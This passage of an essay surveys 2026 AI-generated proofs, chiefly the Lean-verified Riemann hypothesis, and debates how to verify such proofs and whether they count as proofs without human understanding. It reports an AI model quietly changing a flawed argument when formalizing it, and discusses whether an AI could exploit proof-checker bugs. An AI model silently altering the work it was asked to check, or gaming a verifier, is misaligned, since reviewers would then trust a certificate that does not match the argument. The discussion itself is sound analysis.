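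Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel tools. The narrator answers that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that people may notice applications that metahumans, who don't share human concerns, overlook. The defence is fair, and the work resembles what Cainelli and colleagues plan for their ten machine-made solutions. Today's mathematicians have an important advantage over Chiang's scientists because they can ask an AI system what a lemma is for and get an answer in their own language. Even in the story, experiments have confirmed one group's interpretation of ten-year-old genetics papers. Those scientists are a decade behind, which is better than the outcome of the backlog calculation, where the delay keeps growing.

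One reply to this is that mathematicians already rely on proofs they have never read. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it when the startup Axiom Math formalized it in November. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Mathematicians were right to trust the classification, but the Lean formalization gives them better grounds than the earlier readers did.

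Proofs that nobody has read are not new either. A 2016 proof shows that however one divides the whole numbers into two groups, one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Yu and Jia note that the computer's record of the proof fills about 200 terabytes. But people designed the search and could explain why checking all the cases would settle the question.

There may now be major proofs for which nobody can explain even the plan. Someone who uses the classification can ask a specialist why a particular step works, or whether it would still work under different assumptions. The specialist may know only one part, but other people know the rest. OpenAI stated that its staff helped write up and formalize the August results, but that its system generated the mathematical arguments. Until somebody understands a proof like that, a mathematician with a question about it can only work out the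 answer alone or ask another AI system. The system's answer may be very good, but no colleague yet understands the proof well enough to judge it.

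## What a proof establishes when no one has understood it

The Riemann hypothesis is the most important theorem with a proof that was accepted before anyone understood it. Mathematicians accepted the proof within about a day of its release, when nobody, including the man who released it, could explain it from beginning to end. Two philosophers have since argued that the argument is not yet a proof in the full sense.

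### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Levent Alpöge had planned since his student days to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. According to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's account, the proof came out of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Anthropic's Claude, whereas OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had already worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude got far ahead of him near the end. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives a six-week timeline, from 6 October to 16 November.

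Maier also describes the plan of the proof, as far as Alpöge has given it. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for an analogous problem, where one has to show that an equation over a finite number system does not have too many solutions. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 2)³ is zero three times at 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So if the equation has N solutions and the polynomial is zero M times at each of them, then:

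N × M ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/M

The more often the polynomial vanishes at each solution without its degree growing too much, the tighter the limit on N.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives. A whole number has no derivative in the usual sense, so it was unclear how to use the method on the primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating repeated zeros through a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. If the sum runs up to a million, the chain has on the order of a thousand lifts.

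Another number theorist could not rebuild the proof from this outline, and Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of it. The 17 million lines of Lean he released on 20 November came with only a four-page note. Volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments.

Press reports disagree about the length of the written version. Alpöge's note mentioned one of more than 250,000 pages, too unreadable to post, but three days later he wrote on X that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his explanation that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", meaning that he made the text as long as he could. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ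 giới toán học* (2026) ties that number to Alpöge's earlier project on the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. The 60,000 figure is therefore doubtful, and the 250,000 figure is no basis for concluding that a person would need 50 years to read the proof.

The length of the code is a poor guide too. Alpöge concedes that much of it is redundant. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a group at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long, five days after the original.

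### Four questions for a machine-checked proof

Eight days before the release Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to judge a claim that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), asks four questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the mathematical claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, or something that only looks like it?
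4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well formed, but it is false, so nobody could prove it. Accidentally writing a statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because that statement can have a valid proof.

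Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for a number theorist to check by eye:

If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is Riemann's zeta function, and the negative even numbers are its well-understood "trivial" zeros. The function is infinite at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the hypothesis excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported this part of the library about twenty months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient wording.

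Mathematicians are less sure that some other famous results have been stated correctly in code. Axiom Math's code needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a small mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

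News reports often said that Alpöge had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The official certificate, the Lean community's joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers only the original hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib for the zeta function. Alpöge's main file contains four more theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes fall into classes, such as the primes that end in 7. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein each ran their own checks of all five theorems. So the generalized hypothesis is a theorem for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the much larger families of functions to which mathematicians often apply the name.

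Compiling the code mostly took computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Sutherland, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error on the day of its release. Dozens of other people had done the same by the next afternoon.

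To answer the third question, the volunteers had to rule out that the library contained its own definition of "Riemann hypothesis" that made the theorem trivial. Such a definition could be hard to spot in a library this large. They therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the theorem's statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with what Alpöge's code proves and found an exact match.

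Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in the kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug, but he saw no sign that this had happened. No AI result with a Lean certificate had to be retracted by then, though several without one did. Breitner (2026) confirms in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, but had never seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to.

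The usual defence against a bug in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share the bug. One of them, nanoda, accepted the complete Riemann proof after 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, which Breitner had created shortly before, got through 1.47 million definitions and lemmas in three and a quarter minutes. It offers a stronger guarantee than the others because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

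The joint statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reports that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately, and on 26 November Rubinstein's run of the shortened version passed all six available kernels.

### What people still have to trust

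No checker can establish that Mathlib's definitions describe the zeta function Riemann studied, so people have to read the definitions and judge. They also have to trust compilers and computer chips, though a fault would mislead them only if it produced the same wrong answer on many different machines. And they have to accept three axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the last lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same. Most mathematicians use all three without thinking about it. The guarantee that comes with con-leche also assumes that set theory contains no contradiction, but a contradiction there would undermine most of modern mathematics, including any proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

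The reader of an ordinary long paper has to trust much more than this. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that another number theorist, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers who had gone through it with AI models were reporting problems, and Vakil updated the post to say so. So mathematicians could read Masullo's proof but could not rely on it as they could on the one Alpöge released, which they were unable to read.

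Sutherland has put the exported proof online with instructions. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check instead of taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the theorem.

### When the written proof is a different proof

OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean had not checked the paper.

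Bastounis and colleagues start with a school-level example: the expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Suppose someone "proves" this by factorising it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and saying that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra quietly corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

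The Navier–Stokes code also differs from its paper, although there the mismatch doesn't show that the paper contains a mistake. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's derivatives using the derivatives of another function. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of that function, whereas the closest theorem in Lean uses m + 5. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and like 1/|k|⁴ in the Lean version. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay requires an extra derivative. The function is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and using one more is presumably harmless. A later estimate, about pressure, differs more. The Lean version involves a quantity that isn't in the paper's bound and is proved differently, so the two are hard to compare.

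Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the code certifies the theorem but not the paper. Someone who learns that lemma from the paper is learning a statement that Lean has not checked, so the paper needs referees like any other. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a careful person or an AI system from translating one particular paper faithfully.

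Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoids the problem because it has no paper to mistranslate. Anyone who explains the proof will face the reverse problem, since the explanation could be wrong even though the theorem is certain. Readers might accept the explanation too quickly because they already know the theorem is true.

### Does it count as a proof?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that such results fall short of proofs. They made the case at length about Navier–Stokes. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians grasp what makes a theorem true and tell one another about it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply the same thinking to Alpöge's code. The argument goes roughly like this:

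1. A genuine proof is logically valid, and mathematicians can grasp its ideas and share them.
2. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is valid, but mathematicians cannot yet grasp or share its ideas.
3. So it is not yet a genuine proof.

Premise 2 was nearly true when the code came out, because Alpöge could share little more than an outline. The dispute is over premise 1, which De Toffoli and Duede support in two ways.

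Until recently, nobody could have produced an enormous valid proof without first having some of the ideas that make the theorem true. Validity and intelligibility came together until AI separated them, so mathematicians never had to say which of the two they meant by "proof". That doesn't show that they meant both. Similarly, for a long time everyone who could calculate quickly also understood arithmetic, but we still say that a pocket calculator calculates.

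Their other argument is that a proof gives a person a reason to believe a theorem without depending on anyone's testimony, because in principle he or she can check it alone. Nobody can check 17 million lines alone, but a person who runs Sutherland's files isn't relying on Alpöge's testimony. He or she is relying on a machine, which many mathematicians would think safer than relying on two referees. Running the files doesn't give the person any sense of why the theorem is true, though, so the argument supports the value of understanding rather than a definition of proof.

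Premise 1, that a proof must be intelligible, also has the awkward consequence that an unchanged file could fail to be a proof in November and become one in March because someone had finally understood it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since many things depend on an audience in this way, arguably including jokes. But if the file established the Riemann hypothesis, it would be misleading to call the hypothesis unproved in the meantime, because people would take that to mean that it might be false.

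The opposing view is that a correct derivation is a proof even if nobody reads it. This view goes back to a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago, which does not mention a reader. As *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it, a proof is a finite list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B".

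Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, compares proofs with computer programs. A neural network can beat a chess grandmaster by multiplying tables of numbers, and no one can tell from the tables what it has learned about chess. People still call it a program because it runs. If something can be a program without anyone understanding it, one might ask why a proof has to be understood to count as a proof.

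But Nesterov calls the boast that mathematicians deal in absolute proof "a convenient lie". As far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever tried to publish an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. Taken literally, Hilbert's definition counts the expanded Riemann code as a proof but excludes almost everything in the journals, because articles leave out steps and rely on what readers already know. The usual reply is that one could convert a good article into a formal proof, which De Toffoli and Duede describe as the standard explanation of why informal proofs work at all. But then we call the article a proof only because someone could write the formal version, and that is sometimes hard to do.

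People who prefer the formal definition often care most about reliability. Thomas Hales led the project that formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". The Riemann code is an excellent proof if the goal is reliability.

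### The same quarrel in 1979

Philosophers had much of this argument over Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering one with as few countries as possible. If this map contained a country with only three neighbours, one could shrink that country to nothing, and the resulting map would need only four colours because it had fewer countries. If one then put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for it. The original map would then need only four colours as well, so a smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country.

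Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries. Any smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of them can appear in such a map. The reasoning resembled that of the three-neighbour case but was far longer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one through and take it in as a whole. No one had surveyed the computer's part of this proof, so people who believed it had to believe that a machine had run properly, which is a fact about the physical world, like the result of an experiment. Tymoczko did not want to reject the theorem, but he thought that accepting it meant accepting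 a new and partly empirical kind of proof.

Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about Martians. Their greatest mathematician, Simon, proves many theorems in the normal way, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. Other Martians come to trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out they have one. In Teller's view, surveying is a way of checking a proof, so a proof that nobody can survey is still a proof, but people need another way to check it.

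Lean has strengthened Teller's side, because anyone can run the Riemann proof through half a dozen checkers by different authors, whereas Simon's colleagues could not inspect his reasoning. People have also turned out to be less reliable at surveying proofs than Tymoczko's supporters and opponents tended to assume. In 1981 a student found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's argument that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken repaired it, and the four-colour theorem is now among the formalized results that Hales lists. Although few people now worry about whether the theorem is true, many still share Thurston's wish for a proof that a human being could understand.

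So certainty was separated from understanding about fifty years ago, and the argument over whether the word "proof" should cover both is just as old. The source of the ideas has changed since then. Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves and left the computer mostly repetitive casework, so there was little reason to expect a beautiful idea in any of the cases. In the Riemann proof, the machine supplied a good deal of the strategy, and number theorists have good reason to think that the unread part contains ideas they would want. Alpöge's readers are missing most of the argument, while the mathematicians Tymoczko described were missing only the details.

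### What people know and what they lack

De Toffoli and Duede would agree with Hales that the Lean check is genuine and valuable, and Hales could agree with them that nobody understood the proof when it came out. They differ over a word. Without using it, they could all say that there is a certificate that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not yet an explanation of why.

The word "proof" matters somewhat in practice because prizes and jobs go to people who prove things. Tao's view that a proof is incomplete until a human can properly explain it is partly a view about who deserves those rewards. De Toffoli and Duede also have support from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says it wants a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations because a proof "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". But a committee could withhold a prize until someone explains the result, whether or not it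 calls the code a proof.

The certificate alone gives people quite a lot. Maier mentions that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the original version, or the one for Dirichlet L-functions, no longer depend on an assumption. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, running the test with each whole number up to 2(ln n)² guarantees a correct answer. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 short calculations, which a computer can do easily. That guarantee is now unconditional. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians have had another guaranteed test since 2002, but no one had to understand the Riemann proof to get it.

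We can also say fairly exactly what people lack. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line on which its zeros lie, and it is also a product with one factor for each prime. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with the same kind of symmetry but no such product, and it has zeros off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use the product over primes somewhere, since otherwise it would also prove that their function has no zeros off the line. A person who understood the proof could point to the step that fails for their function, explain why it fails, and judge whether the method will extend to the larger families of functions that Alpöge's theorems don't cover. Lean can confirm that each of the existing steps is sound, but a person has to study the argument to learn which step is crucial.

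David Bessis would say that this missing part has always been mathematicians' real product. His motto is a remark of Thurston's: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, theorems show that somebody has understood something, and the profession came to value them because they are easier to compare than understanding itself.

Bessis offers his own career as evidence. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, he worked out two definitions that made a whole area easier to express. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of a certain kind ought to exist and finding the language for it. He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result permanently raised his standing. He describes himself as two mathematicians, and calls the one who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the much better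 one who wrote the definitions. Others have since used the language, including in a 700-page book.

One career doesn't show that all mathematics works like this, and Hales's engineers and scientists have good reason to want the theorems for their own sake. But Bessis's example shows that a Lean check doesn't measure how useful a proof's new definitions are. The comparison programs check only the definitions that appear in the final statement. In proving the Riemann hypothesis, Claude may have introduced definitions as useful as Bessis's two, or thousands that nobody will want again. The proof would have passed in either case, and the checkers don't help number theorists tell which definitions to learn.

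## Whether machine proofs can be shortened into explanations people can follow

A short explanation of the Riemann proof would show number theorists which of its definitions to learn. Mathematicians have already produced such explanations for some of the year's other machine proofs, in one case within a day. The seven results below are roughly in order of how well people understood them in early December 2026.

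| Result | Announced | What people could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (false) | May | The whole argument, in a few pages |
| Jacobian conjecture (false in three or more dimensions) | July | The whole construction, apart from one coincidence |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (true) | November | The proof, which experts have worked through |
| Euler equations, no outside force | November | The proof, from a readable paper |
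| Navier–Stokes equations, outside force | September | Much of the construction, from other people's papers |
| Navier–Stokes equations, no outside force | November | The strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | An outline |

### Three results that experts have digested

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture consists of three polynomials in three variables. Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 July, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Anyone can check it quickly. The polynomials send (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so no map can reverse them, yet they pass the test for being reversible near every point. But their existence looks miraculous, because passing the test requires a polynomial derived from the three, which could have more than 1,300 coefficients,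 to reduce to a constant, and three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao removed most of the mystery the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), building on a geometric explanation that had already appeared. His version starts from school algebra:

(x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6

The cubic on the right has roots 1, 2 and 3, and any of them could have come from the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic, so it can't be reversed everywhere. But it can be reversed near the original pair, as long as the two factors don't share a root. If the factors change very slightly, the new cubic has roots close to 1, 2 and 3, and the root close to 1 must belong to the linear factor.

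Multiplying polynomials is itself a polynomial map, since each coefficient of the product is a sum of products of the factors' coefficients. So it already behaves in the way the conjecture forbids, and the rest of the work is to get the dimensions right. The factors ax + b and cx² + dx + e have five coefficients between them, while a cubic has four. Tao imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

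ad + bc = 1

The left side of the first condition is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so the condition rules out shared roots. It also fixes the scale, since without it one could double one factor and halve the other without changing the product. The second condition fixes one coefficient of the cubic. With both conditions, the pairs of factors and the cubics each form a three-dimensional set.

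The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, however, so the set of allowed pairs must be equivalent to that space. Three freely chosen numbers must determine all five coefficients through polynomial formulas, and other polynomial formulas must recover the three numbers from the coefficients. These two equations make this possible, which is rare for two equations in five unknowns. If a is not 0, one can solve for d and e. If a is 0, the equations reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. The two cases then fit together smoothly. Up to symmetry, there are three ways to choose the second condition, and Tao admits that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why only this one works.

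In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different explanation, which accounts for the terms that appear in the polynomials but not for their coefficients. Tao's explanation accounts for both. Someone who follows it can say why the example works and what would break it, and still has a good question to think about.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was short from the beginning. *About that Erdős problem*, an essay from May, put the construction at less than five pages. The nine mathematicians who checked it then wrote what they call a "short, digested, human-verified version" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). The proof and overview take about four pages, and the mathematicians' separate reflections take another ten.

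The conjecture grew out of the example of a square grid. The number 65 is 8² + 1² and also 7² + 4². Allowing for signs and order, each point well inside a grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these unit distances. Multiplying 65 by 17, a prime that is also a sum of two squares, doubles the 16 to 32. But each doubling needs a larger prime, so the grid has to grow much faster than the number of neighbours. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points could do substantially better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of unit distances would fall below n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

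The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, and the counterexample replaces them with number systems of much higher dimension. There, one small prime can split into many factors, which supply many doublings without larger primes. The points come from a high-dimensional lattice, and projecting it onto the plane turns certain lattice steps into segments of length exactly one. The gain would disappear if the lattice became too sparse as the dimension grew. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of number systems that avoid this. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to Golod and Shafarevich and to two more recent groups of number theorists.

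Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon took the argument further. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) shows that some sets of n points have at least about n^1.014 unit distances. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.5 for a trillion points, but it grows without limit, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Sawin could hardly have found that exponent without understanding the proof.

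The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much less of its input a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one. If a quantum computer reads the input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. According to the conjecture, any such polynomial that isn't nearly constant has at least one bit with a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary computer can then quickly get a good estimate of the probability on most inputs by repeatedly reading an influential bit and working out which polynomial remains. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November with a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November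 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

### Reading OpenAI's fluid proof

These examples are encouraging, but each had a fairly compact argument for experts to find. OpenAI's September proof about fluids came as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Shortly afterwards, the mathematician Gamburd (2026) noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all the pages. Gamburd ranks proofs by how much of each a human mind has followed, with the least followed at the top. Appel and Haken's proof is below OpenAI's because people devised its strategy. Proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime are above OpenAI's. Gamburd predicts that AI will soon produce these, because training rewards proofs that pass the checker, whether or not readers can follow them.

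On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao warned that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the fluid problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already have good methods for computing flows, and a proof of blowup would not change those methods much. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the ideas they expected to develop while solving it. If an opaque solution came first, they would have much less reason to look for those ideas and might not find them in the solution either.

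In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) identified two features of OpenAI's flow. The flow is perfectly symmetric about an axis inside a shrinking core, and the flow averaged around that axis obeys limits on how fast it can grow, which differ along the axis and across it. They then asked whether a flow with these features could still blow up if the outside force were analytic.

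An analytic function matches a power series near every point, so its values on any small region determine the rest. Not all smooth functions have this property. For example, the function that equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0 has derivatives of every order, but nobody could tell from the flat part that it later rises.

If the force is analytic, so is the flow at each moment before the supposed blowup. Because the flow is symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric everywhere. Constantin and colleagues prove that a symmetric flow within these growth limits cannot blow up. OpenAI's construction therefore needs a force that is smooth but not analytic, and it uses one, built from pieces that switch off completely. Zero force is analytic, so the same design could not have settled the problem without an outside force.

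Constantin and colleagues took the stated properties of OpenAI's construction and worked out what it depends on, which Lean had not done. They say explicitly that they do not claim to have verified the construction. People can evidently understand an important part of a machine proof before reading every line.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) set out to make the proof readable. The construction begins with a flow that nearly satisfies the equations, leaving a remainder. Part of this remainder fades faster than any power of the time left before the blowup, so it can be included in the outside force. A second paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026), describes how rapidly oscillating pulses cancel the rest. Lei and Ren also introduce a new linear model to explain the core of the flow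 more clearly, but they claim "no original mathematical contribution".

Tao put the readable Euler proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu first among the November results, and the proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force second. For the Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The plan was easier to grasp because experts had expected this approach to work.

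An earlier result by Alpöge and Buckmaster shows how much it helps to have an author explain the proof. In August they used AI to extend a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand, and obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. The method adds small, rapid ripples to a slower flow. The slow flow amplifies each ripple until the ripple dominates, while the ripple hardly disturbs the slow flow. The process then repeats at a finer scale. Gamburd recounts that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour. By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions.

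Tao's warning has not come true so far, at least in its strongest form. OpenAI's proof led to a new theorem about symmetric flows and a clearer model of the core, and other mathematicians then solved the harder problem by a different route. But they did so within eleven weeks and with a great deal of AI help. Nobody knows which techniques mathematicians would have invented if they had spent another twenty years on it.

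### First maps of the Riemann proof

Tao noted that the Riemann proof, the last in his ordering, seemed to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to symmetry. He also pointed out that the proof has the advantage of a human author, whom people can ask about it.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components. The difficult part is an estimate about running totals over the prime numbers, minus their expected values. The proof finds combinations of these totals that stay below a bound only slightly higher than √x throughout ranges of x from some large number Y to Y^(3/2). If Y is 10,000, for example, the range ends at a million.

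The other two steps are much more familiar. Analysis shows that such ceilings rule out zeros to the right of the critical line. The zeta function's mirror symmetry then rules out zeros to the left, apart from the trivial ones.

The atlas's makers also checked in Lean that the estimate implies the hypothesis. A number theorist can therefore set the last two steps aside and concentrate on the arithmetic, which contains the theta lifts and most of the unfamiliar ideas. This is a real advance on a list of 175,187 files, but the atlas links only 107 of more than 800,000 definitions and theorems to the code.

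A second map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws every file as a rectangle and colours it by field of mathematics. A classifier chose the fields, and its choices match a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. The map also shows where each step in Alpöge's account seems to appear in the code, and marks some of these matches as weak. Both maps would help someone planning to study the proof, but neither comes close to what Tao did for the Jacobian example.

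The code has shrunk to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. It is far shorter than Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, although the comparison is rough because the two proofs use different languages and libraries. Shorter code at least gives readers less to search. Aaronson, whose reaction Torres records, still expected it to take years to distil the ideas.

### Must a short explanation exist?

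Logicians have known since the 1930s that some quite short theorems have only very long proofs. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so any formula for calculating the limit must be too low for some theorems.

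Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, from the same year, adds that a stronger set of assumptions can shorten some proofs enormously. To see how, fix some axioms and rules, assume that they are consistent, and consider this sentence, which one can translate into a statement about whole numbers:

*This sentence has no proof under these rules with fewer than 10^100 symbols.*

If the sentence had a proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols, the rules would also let us refute it by exhibiting that proof. That would be a contradiction, so the sentence has no such proof and is therefore true. It does have a longer proof, which checks each of the finitely many strings with fewer than 10^100 symbols and shows that none of them proves the sentence.

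This one-paragraph argument depends on the rules being consistent. By another of Gödel's theorems, consistent rules of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Adding consistency as a new axiom gives the sentence a short proof, while its shortest proof without that axiom would not fit in the observable universe. By Gödel's theorem on proof length, for any amount of shortening a computer can calculate, there are theorems whose proofs a stronger system shortens by more.

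The theorem guarantees that some statements have no short proof, and the standard examples are statements about their own proofs. It doesn't identify any theorem that mathematicians already cared about, so it doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis has no short proof. It also doesn't imply that people must give up on a long proof, since the sentence above became easy to prove after one new assumption. A new concept can shorten a proof without any new axiom, as counting colours does for the sawn-off chessboard.

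But there is no logical guarantee that a short proof exists either. Once a theorem has one proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest by trying every shorter string of symbols. There are far too many strings to try, so in practice mathematicians can only look for a better idea.

### How far earlier long proofs shrank

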